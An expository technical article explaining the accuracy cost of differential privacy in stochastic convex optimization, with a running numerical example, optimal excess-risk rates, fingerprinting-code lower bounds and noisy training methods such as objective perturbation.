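# The accuracy cost of differential privacy in stochastic convex optimization, from centralised to distributed training

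## Convex learning, differential privacy and excess risk

Stochastic convex optimization is the problem of choosing a model's parameters to minimize expected loss on new data, given only a finite sample and a loss that is convex in those parameters. Examples include logistic regression, least-squares regression and mean estimation. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a computation's output may depend on any one person's data. NIST, the US standards agency, describes it as a technology that quantifies the privacy risk to individuals whose information appears in a dataset. Dwork and colleagues introduced the definition in 2006. Apple, Google, Meta and LinkedIn have since adopted it, and the US government used it for the 2020 Census release (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024, *Differential Privacy*).

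Algorithms achieve differential privacy through randomness, usually by adding noise, and noise makes a trained model less accurate. The loss in accuracy depends on the number of records, the number of parameters and the strength of the privacy guarantee. It also depends on who holds the data and whom the holders trust.

### The learning problem

Let P be an unknown probability distribution over records, and let x₁, …, xₙ be n independent draws from it. A loss f(w, x) measures how badly the parameters w fit the record x. The learner picks w from a convex set W of d-dimensional vectors with diameter D, so no two vectors in W are more than D apart. For every record, f is convex in w, meaning that its value midway between two parameter vectors never exceeds the average of its values at the two. Every local minimum is therefore a global minimum. The slope of f in w is at most L, the Lipschitz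 constant, so |f(w, x) − f(v, x)| ≤ L‖w − v‖ for all w and v in W.

The learner would like to minimise the population risk F(w) = E[f(w, x)], the expected loss on a fresh record from P. Nobody can compute F, because nobody knows P. What the learner can compute is the empirical risk, the average loss on the training sample itself:

F̂(w) = (1/n) Σ f(w, xᵢ).

Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2019), in *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Optimal Rates*, judge an algorithm with output ŵ by its excess risk (they say "excess population loss"):

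E[F(ŵ)] − min F(w), with the minimum over all w in W.

The expectation is over the random sample and the algorithm's random choices. Excess risk is zero for the best model in W and at most LD, since no two models in W are more than D apart. Excess empirical risk is defined the same way, with F̂ in place of F. The two can differ a good deal, because a model may fit its sample better than it fits the population. Feldman, Koren and Talwar (2020), in *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization*, point out that most earlier work on private convex optimization treated only the empirical version, which they call the easier problem.

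Logistic regression shows what the symbols mean in practice. Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will return within a month. A record consists of a feature vector a, rescaled to have length at most 1, and a label y equal to +1 (the patient returned) or −1. The loss is

f(w, (a, y)) = ln(1 + exp(−y⟨w, a⟩)),

where ⟨w, a⟩ is the inner product of the two vectors. Its gradient in w is the vector a multiplied by a number between −1 and 1, so the slope is never more than 1 and L = 1 will do.

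### Notation and a running example

Papers on this subject use the same letters for different things. Bassily and colleagues, for instance, write m for the batch size and M for the radius of the parameter set. The table fixes one meaning for each letter and gives the values used in a recurring example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| n | total number of records | 1,000,000 |
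| N | number of data holders or users | depends on the setting |
| m | records per holder, so that n = N·m | depends on the setting |
| d | number of model parameters | 1,000 |
| L | largest slope of the loss | 1 |
| D | diameter of the parameter set | 1 |
| ε, δ | privacy budget | 1 and 10⁻¹² |

A single registry with every record has N = 1 and m = n. The same million records could instead be split among 100 hospitals with 10,000 each, or a million phones with one each. As long as one trusted party holds all the records, only n matters. Setting L = D = 1 only fixes the units, so that excess risk lies between 0 and 1. The error rates below omit constant factors but keep √ln(1/δ), which is about 5.3 in the example and too large to ignore.

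### What differential privacy guarantees

Trained models can expose their training records. In *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) proved that someone who knows all records but one can compute the missing record exactly from an optimally fitted logistic regression with an intercept, whether or not the model overfits. Gradients that participants share during training can also expose records. In *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) recovered 94–100% of ImageNet batches of up to 128 images merely by observing an honestly trained network. However, *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) finds that a different kind of attack, which searches for the images by numerical optimization, is unlikely to succeed against modern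 configurations.

Publishing exact averages can reveal one person's data. Fioretto and colleagues imagine a company of 25 employees that announces an average salary of $500,000, hires a 26th person, and then announces an average of $505,000. Neither announcement reveals the new employee's salary by itself, but anyone who multiplies each average by the number of employees and subtracts the totals learns that it is $630,000. With a little noise added to each average, an observer could no longer tell how much of the change came from the new employee.

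The formal definition compares two datasets. Call S and S′ neighbours if they have the same size and differ in exactly one record. A randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours and every set O of possible outputs,

Pr[M(S) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(S′) ∈ O] + δ.

The bound holds in both directions because S and S′ are interchangeable. The probabilities come only from the algorithm's randomness and require no assumption about the data. The guarantee holds even against an observer who has unlimited computing power and knows every other record. The pair (ε, δ) is the privacy budget.

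At ε = 1, the factor e^ε is about 2.72. Suppose the hospital's training run flags a certain ward as high-risk with probability 10% when a stranger's record replaces one patient's. With the patient's own record in the data, this probability lies between 3.7% and 27%, and δ is too small to change either figure. By Bayes' rule, an observer's odds after reading the output equal the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the two probabilities. Ignoring δ, an observer who starts with even odds that the data contains the patient's record rather than the stranger's can therefore reach odds of at most 2.72 to 1, a probability of 73%. An observer who starts at 1 to 100 can reach at most 2.72 to 100. At ε = 0 and δ = 0, the odds would not change, but the output would not depend on the data.

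The parameter δ allows for very rare failures, and a deliberately bad algorithm shows how small it needs to be. An algorithm that publishes each record in full with probability δ, and otherwise withholds it, satisfies the definition with ε = 0. With δ = 1/n, it would expose one person per run on average. With a million records and δ = 10⁻¹², the expected number of people exposed per run is one millionth. Bassily and colleagues state their main algorithm for δ ≤ 1/n², which the running example just meets.

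Some authors define neighbours by the addition or removal of a record rather than its replacement. The difference is small, since a replacement is a removal followed by an addition. Steinke (2022) notes in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* that an (ε, δ) guarantee for addition and removal therefore becomes a (2ε, (1 + e^ε)δ) guarantee for replacement. It matters more whether the protected unit is one record or everything a person contributed. For now, the unit is one record.

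Differential privacy does not prevent others from drawing conclusions about a participant. Fioretto and colleagues give the example of a smoker who joins a medical study that finds smoking causes lung cancer. An insurer may then raise the smoker's premium, but differential privacy does not count this harm as a privacy breach, because the study would have reached the same finding without the smoker. This matters for machine learning because a model is useful to the extent that it captures facts about the population, and those facts barely depend on any single record.

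### Sensitivity and Gaussian noise

To hide one record's influence on a result, one has to know how large that influence can be. For a function g that maps a dataset to a vector, the sensitivity is the largest change that a single replacement can cause:

Δ = max ‖g(S) − g(S′)‖ over all neighbouring S and S′.

The Gaussian mechanism computes g(S) and adds independent normal noise with mean zero and variance σ² to every coordinate. Steinke shows that the following choice is enough for (ε, δ)-differential privacy:

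σ² = 2Δ²(ln(1/δ) + ε)/ε².

For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻¹², this gives σ ≈ 7.6Δ, so the noise in each coordinate is typically several times larger than the biggest shift any one record can produce. An exact calculation allows somewhat less noise, but this version makes the dependence on δ and ε easier to follow.

The formula comes from the privacy loss, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability density of the observed output under S and its density under S′. If the loss is 0, the output is equally likely under both datasets. A loss of 1 means that it is e times likelier under S. With Gaussian noise the privacy loss is itself a normal random variable, with mean ρ = Δ²/(2σ²) and variance 2ρ in the worst case. A standard tail bound says that it exceeds ε with probability at most exp(−(ε − ρ)²/(4ρ)). Set that probability equal to δ. When ρ is much smaller than ε, the exponent is roughly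 −ε²σ²/(2Δ²), and solving for σ gives

σ ≈ Δ√(2 ln(1/δ))/ε.

The factor √ln(1/δ) is the increase in noise needed to push the tail of a bell curve below δ. It grows very slowly as δ shrinks. Going from δ = 10⁻⁶ to δ = 10⁻¹² makes the failure a million times less likely and the noise only 1.4 times larger, whereas halving ε doubles the noise.

### Post-processing, composition and sampling

A training algorithm computes something from the data, uses the result to decide what to compute next, and may repeat this many thousands of times, so it releases more than one noisy vector. Three rules make it possible to track the privacy budget across these steps.

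Post-processing costs nothing. If h is any function that does not consult the data again, then h(M(S)) satisfies the same guarantee as M(S), because

Pr[h(M(S)) ∈ O] = Pr[M(S) ∈ h⁻¹(O)],

and the definition already bounds the right-hand side. Here h⁻¹(O) is the set of outputs that h sends into O. Rounding a noisy vector, projecting it back into W or plotting it on a chart leaves the budget where it was.

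Repeated use of the data does cost something. In the simplest accounting the budgets add up, so that k releases at ε₀ each come to kε₀. Steinke proves that for the pure version of the definition, with δ = 0, nothing better is possible in general. Allowing a small δ changes this substantially: k algorithms, each ε₀-private, are together (ε, δ)-private with

ε = kε₀²/2 + ε₀√(2k ln(1/δ)).

The improvement arises because privacy losses partly cancel. Some outputs are more likely under S and others under S′, so the total loss behaves like a random walk with a slight drift. For 10,000 steps at ε₀ = 0.001, simple addition gives a total ε of 10, which is close to no protection, while the formula above gives about 0.75 at δ = 10⁻¹². The accounting is simpler for the Gaussian mechanism because the values of ρ add exactly. Releasing T noisy vectors of the same sensitivity under a fixed total budget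 therefore requires noise that grows like √T, not T. The rule also holds when each step depends on the outputs of earlier steps, as in gradient descent.

The last rule concerns random sampling. Suppose that an algorithm is (ε, δ)-private on whatever data it receives, but runs on a random subset in which each record appears with probability p. Measured against the full dataset, it is (ε′, pδ)-private with

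ε′ = ln(1 + p(e^ε − 1)),

which for small ε is close to pε. A batch of 1,000 records out of a million has p = 0.001, and a step with ε = 1 on the batch costs about 0.0017 on the whole. The reason is that a given record is absent from most batches, and an observer does not know which ones contain it. That second condition is easy to overlook: the identity of the batch has to stay secret.

To a first approximation, sampling does not reduce the noise, because the average over a batch of pn records is 1/p times as sensitive to each record as the average over all n, which cancels the gain in ε′. The benefit is mainly in computation, since each step handles a thousand gradients instead of a million. Steinke also warns against converting each noisy step to an (ε, δ) guarantee, then applying the sampling rule, then composing. This bounds the tail of the privacy loss twice and adds an unnecessary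 factor of about √ln(1/δ). Finer methods track the whole distribution of the privacy loss through all the steps and convert to (ε, δ) only at the end.

### A private mean, worked in full

Let each record now be a vector xᵢ in d dimensions with length at most 1, and let the task be to release the sample mean x̄ = (1/n) Σ xᵢ. Replacing one vector of length at most 1 by another changes the sum by at most 2, so the sensitivity of the mean is

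Δ = 2/n.

Putting this into the Gaussian mechanism gives noise in each coordinate with standard deviation

σ = (2/n) · √(2(ln(1/δ) + ε))/ε.

The noise vector has d independent coordinates, each with variance σ². Its expected squared length is dσ², and its typical length is therefore

σ√d = 2√2 · √(d(ln(1/δ) + ε))/(εn).

Dropping the constant, and the ε that stands beside the much larger ln(1/δ), leaves the error due to privacy:

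√(d ln(1/δ))/(εn).

For the running example, ln(1/δ) is 27.6, so d ln(1/δ) is about 27,600. Its square root is 166, and dividing that root by a million gives 0.00017.

Even without noise, the sample mean x̄ would differ from the true mean μ. Because the records are independent, the expected squared distance between x̄ and μ is at most 1/n, and the typical distance is at most 1/√n = 0.001. The sampling error is thus about six times the privacy error. The two errors are independent, so their squares add, giving a total of 0.00101. This total leaves out the constant 2√2 in the privacy error. With the constant included, the privacy error is 0.00048 and the total is about 0.0011, so a strong privacy guarantee for a million people increases the error by about 11%.

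The dimension d appears in the privacy error but not in the sampling bound. A single record can move the mean in only one direction, but that direction isn't known in advance, so the noise has to cover all d dimensions. The privacy error also shrinks faster as the dataset grows, at a rate of 1/n compared with 1/√n for the sampling error. With 10,000 records instead of a million, and everything else unchanged, the privacy error would be 0.017 and the sampling error 0.01. Privacy therefore adds more error than sampling when the dataset is small and there are many parameters.

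Nearly the same calculation applies to training. The gradient of the empirical risk at any fixed w is a mean of n vectors, one per record, each of length at most L. Its sensitivity is therefore at most 2L/n, and a noisy gradient is a private mean multiplied by L. Logistic regression needs many such gradients at different points, so composition is used to bound their total privacy loss.

For one simple loss a single private mean is all that the learner needs. Take f(w, x) = −⟨w, x⟩, which is convex with slope at most 1. The population risk is then −⟨w, μ⟩, so the best parameters w* are those in W that reach furthest in the direction of μ. Release the noisy mean x̃, and let ŵ be the point of W that reaches furthest in the direction of x̃. By post-processing, this choice uses up no further budget. Since ⟨ŵ, x̃⟩ is at least ⟨w*, x̃⟩,

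F(ŵ) − F(w*) = ⟨w* − ŵ, μ⟩ ≤ ⟨w* − ŵ, μ − x̃⟩ ≤ D‖μ − x̃‖.

The error in the mean gives a bound on excess risk, with a sampling term of order D/√n and a privacy term of order D√(d ln(1/δ))/(εn). Feldman and colleagues give the same two terms, multiplied by L, for general convex losses, where their sum is the optimal rate.

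## The smallest possible error when one trusted party holds the data

Suppose that one registry holds all n records and that only the trained model leaves it. Differential privacy of the released model, with a trusted party seeing the raw data, goes by the name of central privacy. For convex losses with slope at most L on a set of diameter D, the lowest excess risk that a private algorithm can guarantee is, up to a constant factor,

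LD · (1/√n + √(d ln(1/δ))/(εn)).

This rate is optimal, meaning that some algorithm attains it and no algorithm can guarantee a smaller error. In 2019 Bassily and colleagues attained it with a form of noisy gradient descent. Leaving out δ, the best earlier guarantee was the larger of d^(1/4)/√n and √d/(εn), which is 0.0056 in the running example, compared with 0.0010 for the optimal rate. Menart and Nikolov (2025), in *On the Gradient Complexity of Private Optimization with Private Oracles*, treat the rate as established and study how much computation private training requires.

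### Two terms and a crossover

Both terms also appear in the error of the private mean. The sampling term, LD/√n, is present even without a privacy constraint. The privacy term, LD√(d ln(1/δ))/(εn), doubles when ε halves or when the number of parameters, d, quadruples.

The two terms are equal when √(d ln(1/δ))/(εn) = 1/√n, which gives

d = ε²n/ln(1/δ).

With a million records, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻¹², the sampling and privacy terms are equal at 1,000,000/27.6, or about 36,000 parameters. A model with fewer parameters loses more accuracy to sampling than to privacy. The table evaluates both terms for n = 1,000,000 and L = D = 1.

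| ε | Sampling term (any d) | Privacy term, d = 1,000 | Privacy term, d = 36,000 | Privacy term, d = 1,000,000 | Crossover d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0017 | 0.010 | 0.053 | 360 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.00017 | 0.0010 | 0.0053 | 36,000 |
| 8 | 0.001 | 0.00002 | 0.00012 | 0.00066 | 2,300,000 |

Bassily and colleagues state their theorem for ε ≤ 1, so the row for ε = 8 applies the formula outside the theorem's stated range. The crossover is proportional to ε², so making ε ten times smaller lowers it a hundredfold.

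An analyst can use the same formula to work out how many records to collect. Reducing the sampling term to 0.01 takes 10,000 records. Reducing the privacy term to 0.01 at ε = 1 takes about 17,000 records for 1,000 parameters and about 530,000 for a million parameters.

A w chosen without looking at the data has excess risk at most LD. Once √(d ln(1/δ)) reaches εn, the formula gives at least LD, so in the worst case private training does no better than ignoring the data. For a registry of 1,000 patients, with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻¹², this happens at about 36,000 parameters.

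### In what sense privacy is free

Below the crossover, the whole rate is at most twice the sampling term. As the dataset grows with d and ε fixed, the privacy term becomes negligible by comparison. Bassily and colleagues note that this goes against the intuition from earlier work on empirical risk. A learner without privacy can minimise the training loss exactly, so all the error in empirical risk comes from privacy, whatever the value of n. Excess risk includes sampling error even without privacy, and this can be much larger than the error privacy adds.

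Privacy is "free" only up to a constant factor, which matters to anyone who has to collect the data. At the crossover the two terms add up to 0.002. If the formula were exact, a private learner would need about 2.6 million records to reach the 0.001 that a non-private learner gets from one million, or about 1.3 million records if there were 1,000 parameters. The guarantee that Bassily and colleagues prove is looser. It bounds the excess risk by 10 times the larger of the two terms, with the radius of W in place of the diameter. For a ball of diameter 1, this gives 0.005 in the running example, five times the sampling term.

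Privacy can add more error, relative to sampling, than a comparison based on L suggests. The noise has to cover the steepest loss that any possible record could produce, whereas the sampling error depends on how much the records actually vary. Suppose the task is to estimate a mean and every record in the registry has length 0.01, but the analyst can guarantee only that no record is longer than 1. The sampling error is then at most 0.01/√n = 0.00001, while the privacy error stays at 0.00017. The privacy error is at least 17 times the sampling error, even though 1,000 parameters is far below the nominal crossover.

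The theorem also assumes a convex loss. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so it gives no guarantee for them on either side of the crossover.

### The limit set by sampling

A proof that the rate is optimal must cover every private algorithm, including those with unlimited computing time. It can treat the two terms separately, because the larger of two numbers is at least half their sum.

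The sampling term comes from ordinary statistics. Let W be the interval from −D/2 to D/2, let each record y be +1 or −1, and let the loss be f(w, y) = −Lyw. The probability of +1 is ½(1 + 1/√n) in one population and ½(1 − 1/√n) in another. For a million records, these are 50.05% and 49.95%. The best w is the endpoint with the more common sign, and choosing the other endpoint raises the expected loss by LD/√n.

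In a sample of n records, the population's more common sign outnumbers the other by √n on average, with a standard deviation of about √n. The sample majority therefore differs from the population majority about 16% of the time, and no other rule does better on both populations. The expected excess risk is at least 0.16·LD/√n on one of the two populations. *Public-data Assisted Private Stochastic Optimization* (2024) uses a one-dimensional linear loss of this kind for its own 1/√n bound.

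### From optimization to estimating a mean

The lower bound for the privacy term also uses a linear loss, f(w, x) = −⟨w, x⟩. In *Private Empirical Risk Minimization, Revisited*, Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014) let W be the ball of radius 1 and let every coordinate of a record be +1/√d or −1/√d. Each record then has length 1, so L = 1 and D = 2. As shown earlier, an accurate private mean yields a good w for this loss. The lower bound needs the converse, that a good w yields an accurate mean.

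The empirical risk is −⟨w, x̄⟩, and its minimiser over the ball is w* = x̄/‖x̄‖. For any output ŵ in the ball,

F̂(ŵ) − F̂(w*) = ‖x̄‖(1 − ⟨ŵ, w*⟩) ≥ ½‖x̄‖ · ‖ŵ − w*‖².

If the empirical risk is low, ŵ must therefore point in nearly the same direction as x̄. Multiplying ŵ by ‖x̄‖, which the construction fixes in advance, gives an estimate of x̄ with error ‖x̄‖ · ‖ŵ − w*‖. This estimate is as private as ŵ because post-processing preserves differential privacy.

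Suppose every private estimate of x̄ has an error of at least e, and choose the data so that ‖x̄‖ is about e. Then ‖ŵ − w*‖ is at least a positive constant, and the inequality gives an excess empirical risk of at least order e. The remaining step is to find how large e must be.

### Why an accurate mean reveals who is in the data

The answer comes from fingerprinting codes, which Boneh and Shaw introduced for watermarking copyrighted content. A publisher hides a different string of d bits, called a codeword, in each customer's copy. Some customers may combine their copies into a pirated one. The standard assumption is that wherever their codewords all have the same bit, the pirated copy has that bit too. A fingerprinting code consists of a way to generate codewords and a tracing procedure. Given a pirated copy, the procedure names a guilty customer with high probability and almost never names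 an innocent one. Tardos constructed codes that handle n customers with codewords of roughly n² bits.

Bun, Ullman and Vadhan (2013), in *Fingerprinting Codes and the Price of Approximate Differential Privacy*, turned these codes into an attack on accurate statistics:

1. Make each codeword one person's record, so that column j holds everybody's answer to the j-th yes-or-no question.
2. Let an algorithm publish the share of 1s in each column, accurate to within 1/3.
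3. Round every published share to 0 or 1. A column of all 1s has a published share of at least 2/3, which rounds to 1, and a column of all 0s rounds to 0. The rounded answers therefore form a valid pirated copy.
4. Run the tracer on the rounded answers. It names a person whose record is in the data.

An algorithm that allows such tracing cannot be private. Suppose there are 1,000 people and the tracer names one of them with probability at least 0.6. Then it names some particular person with probability at least 0.0006. If we replace that person's record with a dummy, the tracer should almost never name them, say with probability at most one in a million. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻¹², differential privacy would then cap the original probability at about 2.7 in a million, but 0.0006 is over 200 times higher than that.

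A private algorithm can achieve this accuracy only if the codewords are too short for tracing, so n must be at least about √d. Bun and colleagues point out that, without privacy, on the order of ln d records are enough to estimate all d population means to constant accuracy. For a million attributes, ignoring constants, that is about 14 records without privacy and at least 1,000 with it.

A later form of the argument shows more directly where √d comes from. Draw a vector θ uniformly from [−1, 1]^d, then draw records whose coordinates are independently +1 or −1 with mean θ. If A(S) is the algorithm's estimate of the mean, give each person the score

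Zᵢ = ⟨A(S), xᵢ − θ⟩,

which measures how strongly the estimate correlates with that person's deviation from the population mean. Menart and Nikolov use the fact that an accurate estimate makes the n scores add up to at least d/6 in expectation. Someone outside the dataset has an expected score of zero, with a typical size of at most √d. For small ε and negligible δ, privacy allows a participant's expected score to be only about ε√d higher. Hence d/6 ≤ nε√d, and n must be at least √d/(6ε).

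Tracing also works outside such constructions. *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data* (Dwork, Smith, Steinke and colleagues, 2017) describes the attack of Homer and colleagues on data from genome-wide association studies, which search for genetic variants linked to a disease. The attacker has a person's genetic data and the averages for a study's participants, and wants to know whether that person took part. If the averages are exact and the attributes independent, the attacker can answer with an error probability of at most δ using about n ln(1/δ) attributes and on the order of n reference samples from the population.

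### How accuracy and δ enter the bound

So far the permitted error has been a constant fraction of the largest possible one. Bun and colleagues extend the bound to smaller errors by padding the dataset. Put n₀ ≈ √d/ε coded records among n, and let all the others be dummies that everybody knows. Anyone can subtract the dummies from an estimate of the overall mean and multiply by n/n₀ to get an estimate of the coded records' mean. The multiplication also scales up the error e, to e·n/n₀. Since private estimates of the coded mean have at least a constant error, e is at least of order n₀/n, or

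√d/(εn).

If the dummies come in opposite pairs that cancel, the length of the overall mean is of the same order, as the argument for the linear loss requires. With d = 1,000 and ε = 1, only about 32 of the million records in the hard dataset are coded.

Steinke and Ullman (2015), in *Between Pure and Approximate Differential Privacy*, obtain the missing factor √ln(1/δ) by duplicating records. They take n/k people and enter each person's record k times. Changing one person's data then changes k rows, so a guarantee with ε = 1 weakens to ε = k for each person, and δ is multiplied by roughly e^k. Tracing still contradicts this weaker guarantee as long as e^k·δ is well below k/n, so k can be of order ln(1/δ). To keep the probability of a false accusation down to δ, the code needs about (n/k)² ln(1/δ) bits, which is n²/ln(1/δ) for this k. If d is larger than that, tracing succeeds, so an accurate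 private algorithm needs n to be at least of order √(d ln(1/δ)).

The proof requires δ to be somewhat smaller than 1/n but not exponentially small in n, and the running example meets both conditions. *The Power of Sampling* (2021) proves a lower bound with the same factor directly for private empirical risk, even when the parameter set has no boundary.

### From training data to new data

A bound on empirical risk does not automatically apply to excess risk. The population mean is less closely tied to the people in the sample than the sample mean is, so it might conceivably be easier to estimate privately. Bassily and colleagues rule this out by treating the dataset as a population.

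Suppose that an algorithm A has excess risk at most γ for every distribution. Given any dataset S of n records, we can draw n records from it at random with replacement and run A on them. These records are independent draws from the distribution that gives each record of S probability 1/n, and the population risk under that distribution is exactly the empirical risk on S. The combined procedure therefore has excess empirical risk at most γ on S, and every lower bound for private empirical risk also applies to γ.

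Resampling weakens the privacy guarantee because a person's record may enter the new sample more than once. It appears once on average and more than three times with a probability of about 2%. Bassily and colleagues allow for as many as 4 ln(2/δ) copies, which is 113 in the running example, and this weakens their lower bound by a factor of that size. Menart and Nikolov avoid most of the loss by using the facts that large numbers of copies are rare and that an observer does not know how often a record appears. They show that if A is (ε, δ)-private with ε ≤ 1/6, the combined procedure is (6ε, eδ)-private, where e here is the base of the natural logarithm. This weakens the lower bound by only a constant factor.

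They also give a conversion in the other direction, showing that an algorithm with excess empirical risk α can be used to build one with excess risk of about α + LD/√n, up to logarithmic factors. Apart from the sampling error, learning about the population is therefore essentially no harder than private training on a fixed dataset.

A second approach needs no resampling, because the codewords in Tardos's code are already independent draws from a distribution with a randomly chosen mean. Bun and colleagues show that the tracer succeeds when given an accurate estimate of this population mean, just as it does when given an accurate estimate of the sample mean.

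An algorithm whose worst-case error is well below the private rate therefore cannot be differentially private, but this does not establish how much it reveals. *On Traceability in $\ell_p$ Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2025) studies whether algorithms with errors between the sampling limit and the private rate must memorise training records and, if so, how many.

### What "worst case" means

The lower bound means that for every private algorithm there is a distribution consistent with L and D on which its excess risk is at least of the stated order. The same algorithm may do far better on other distributions.

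The linear loss shows how large the difference can be. Let W again be the ball of radius 1, and suppose a private estimate of the mean μ is off by about 0.001, sampling error included. The excess risk is ‖μ‖(1 − cos φ), where φ is the angle between the estimate and μ. If μ has length about 0.001, the estimate may point in a badly wrong direction, and the excess risk is around 0.001. If μ has length 0.5, the same error turns the direction by at most about 0.002 radians, and the excess risk is about 0.000001.

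Prior knowledge can also make a dataset easier to summarise privately. Dwork and colleagues give the example of a data holder who already knows the population mean and publishes it instead of the sample mean. The published mean differs from the sample mean by a typical error of 1/√n per attribute, but it reveals nothing about who is in the sample because it does not depend on the sample. The fingerprinting proofs therefore draw the population mean at random, because tracing works only if the algorithm has to learn the mean from the records.

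The privacy guarantee must hold for every dataset, even though the error can vary with the data, so the data holder cannot add less noise just because they expect an easy dataset.

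## How noisy gradient descent reaches the optimal rate

By 2014, private algorithms could fit a training sample about as well as the lower bound allows. Bassily, Smith and Thakurta proved that a form of noisy gradient descent has an excess empirical risk of order LD√d/(εn), up to logarithmic factors. Including the factor √ln(1/δ), this is 0.00017 in the running example. The best guarantee for new data was much weaker, and nobody closed the gap until 2019. The 2019 algorithm resembles the 2014 one, and the main advance was a better argument for why it does not overfit.

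### Why a good fit is not enough

A low empirical risk F̂(ŵ) is useful only if the population risk F(ŵ) is close to it. The standard way to ensure this is uniform convergence, which bounds the gap |F(w) − F̂(w)| for all w in W at once. The excess risk is then at most the excess empirical risk plus twice the largest gap, however the algorithm chose ŵ. *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Feldman, 2016) proved that the largest gap can be of order LD√(d/n). In the running example, LD√(d/n) is 0.032, almost 200 times the error of the private fit. When d is of order n, the bound is of order LD, which is too large to give any guarantee.

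The gap can do real damage. Feldman takes W to be the ball of radius 1 and fixes a collection of 2^(d/6) unit vectors, any two of which have an inner product of at most 1/2. Each record is a random subset V of the collection, containing every vector with probability 1/2, and the loss is

f(w, V) = max{1/2, the largest ⟨v, w⟩ over v in V}.

Suppose d = 600 and n = 100. Each of the 2¹⁰⁰ vectors is missing from all 100 records with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so there is about a 63% chance that at least one vector v is missing from every record. Setting w = v then gives a loss of 1/2 on the whole sample, which is the lowest possible value. A fresh record contains v half the time, and its loss is then 1 instead of 1/2, so the population risk is 3/4 and the excess risk is 1/4.

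This loss also has harmless minimisers, such as the origin. Burla and Livni (2026), in *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, constructed losses with no harmless minimisers. When d = 6n, with probability at least 1/2, every w whose empirical risk is within about n^(−3/2) of the minimum has constant excess risk. To avoid this error, a learner must keep its empirical risk further above the minimum.

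With fewer parameters, the danger is smaller. *The Sample Complexity of ERMs in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff, 2023) showed that any near-minimiser of the empirical risk has an excess risk of at most about d/n + 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. So when d is at most √n, which is 1,000 in the running example, an accurate private fit is also nearly optimal on new data. But the theorem's constants are large, so for a million records and 1,000 parameters on the ball of radius 1, it only bounds the excess risk by 0.96. At the crossover of 36,000 parameters, d/n is 0.036 even without constants, while the optimal rate is 0.002.

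### Uniform stability

A better bound has to use some property of the algorithm that produced ŵ. An algorithm A is α-uniformly stable if replacing one training record changes its expected loss on any record z by at most α:

E f(A(S), z) − E f(A(S′), z) ≤ α for all neighbours S and S′ and all z.

The expectation is over the algorithm's own randomness. In *Train faster, generalize better*, Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015) prove that the population risk of a stable algorithm's output exceeds its empirical risk by at most α on average. Their short proof compares two models, one trained on the sample S and the other on S with xᵢ replaced by a fresh record x′. The first model was trained without x′, so its expected loss on x′ is the population risk. The second was trained with x′, so its expected loss on x′, averaged over i, is the expected empirical risk. The two training sets are neighbours, so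 the two losses differ by at most α in expectation.

Differential privacy is itself a form of stability. Under an (ε, δ) guarantee, replacing one record changes the expected loss by at most (e^ε − 1 + δ)LD, or about εLD for small ε. A later version of the 2014 paper, *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (2014), uses this to bound the excess risk by a constant times

LD(ε + √d/(εn)),

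up to logarithmic factors. At ε = 1 the bound exceeds LD and is useless. The remedy is to run the algorithm with a smaller ε than anyone asked for. The two terms are equal at ε = d^(1/4)/√n, and their sum is then of order d^(1/4)/√n. If the required ε is smaller still, the term √d/(εn) dominates. This is the source of the 2014 bound, max(d^(1/4)/√n, √d/(εn)).

To rule out overfitting in the running example, the algorithm would have to run at ε = 0.0056, which means adding about 180 times as much noise as the privacy budget requires. When d is of order n, the bound becomes n^(−1/4), or 0.032 for a million records.

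This problem did not arise for generalized linear models, where the loss depends on w only through an inner product ⟨w, a⟩, as in logistic regression. For these models, the 2014 paper already obtained the sampling rate 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, when n is much larger than d/ε².

### Adding noise only once

An older approach, output perturbation, trains without noise and then adds noise to the finished model. The minimiser must be stable when one record is replaced, so the learner adds a regulariser and minimises F̂(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖². Replacing one record changes the gradient of this objective by at most 2L/n. The objective has curvature of at least λ in every direction, so its minimiser moves by at most 2L/(λn), which is the sensitivity for the Gaussian mechanism.

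A small λ makes the minimiser sensitive, and a large λ pulls it away from the best model. Ignoring constants, the noise raises the risk by L²√(d ln(1/δ))/(λεn) and the regulariser raises it by λD². At the best λ, the sum is of order

LD(d ln(1/δ))^(1/4)/√(εn),

or 0.013 in the running example, about eleven times the optimal rate. The method is simple and it allows any solver that finds the minimiser. Lowy and Razaviyayn (2021), in *Output Perturbation for Differentially Private Convex Optimization*, returned to it with objectives other than average loss in mind, such as fairness and robustness.

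Objective perturbation adds the noise before training. Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate (2009), in an earlier paper also titled *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, studied both methods for linear classifiers whose feature vectors have length at most 1. In the version that Bassily and colleagues analysed in 2019, the learner draws one Gaussian vector G and releases

ŵ = argmin over W of F̂(w) + ⟨G, w⟩/n + λ‖w‖².

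To see why this is private, suppose the minimum lies inside W. The gradient is zero there, so G = −n(∇F̂(ŵ) + 2λŵ). An observer who sees ŵ can compute the G that each of two neighbouring datasets would have needed to produce it, and these two vectors are at most 2L apart. In the running example each coordinate of G has a standard deviation of 16.6, so neither vector is much more likely than the other.

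The probability density of ŵ also depends on how quickly the minimiser moves as G changes, which depends on the curvature of the loss. To control this effect, the standard proof requires the matrix of second derivatives of each record's loss to have rank at most 1, as in generalized linear models. It also requires β, the maximum rate at which the gradient of the loss changes, to be at most εnλ. Logistic regression with feature vectors of length at most 1 has β = 1/4, while εnλ is about 5,800 in the running example.

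Under these conditions, Bassily and colleagues proved that objective perturbation attains the optimal excess risk. The regulariser provides the stability. In the running example, with a ball of diameter 1, their bound is 0.0015 for objective perturbation and 0.005 for noisy gradient descent.

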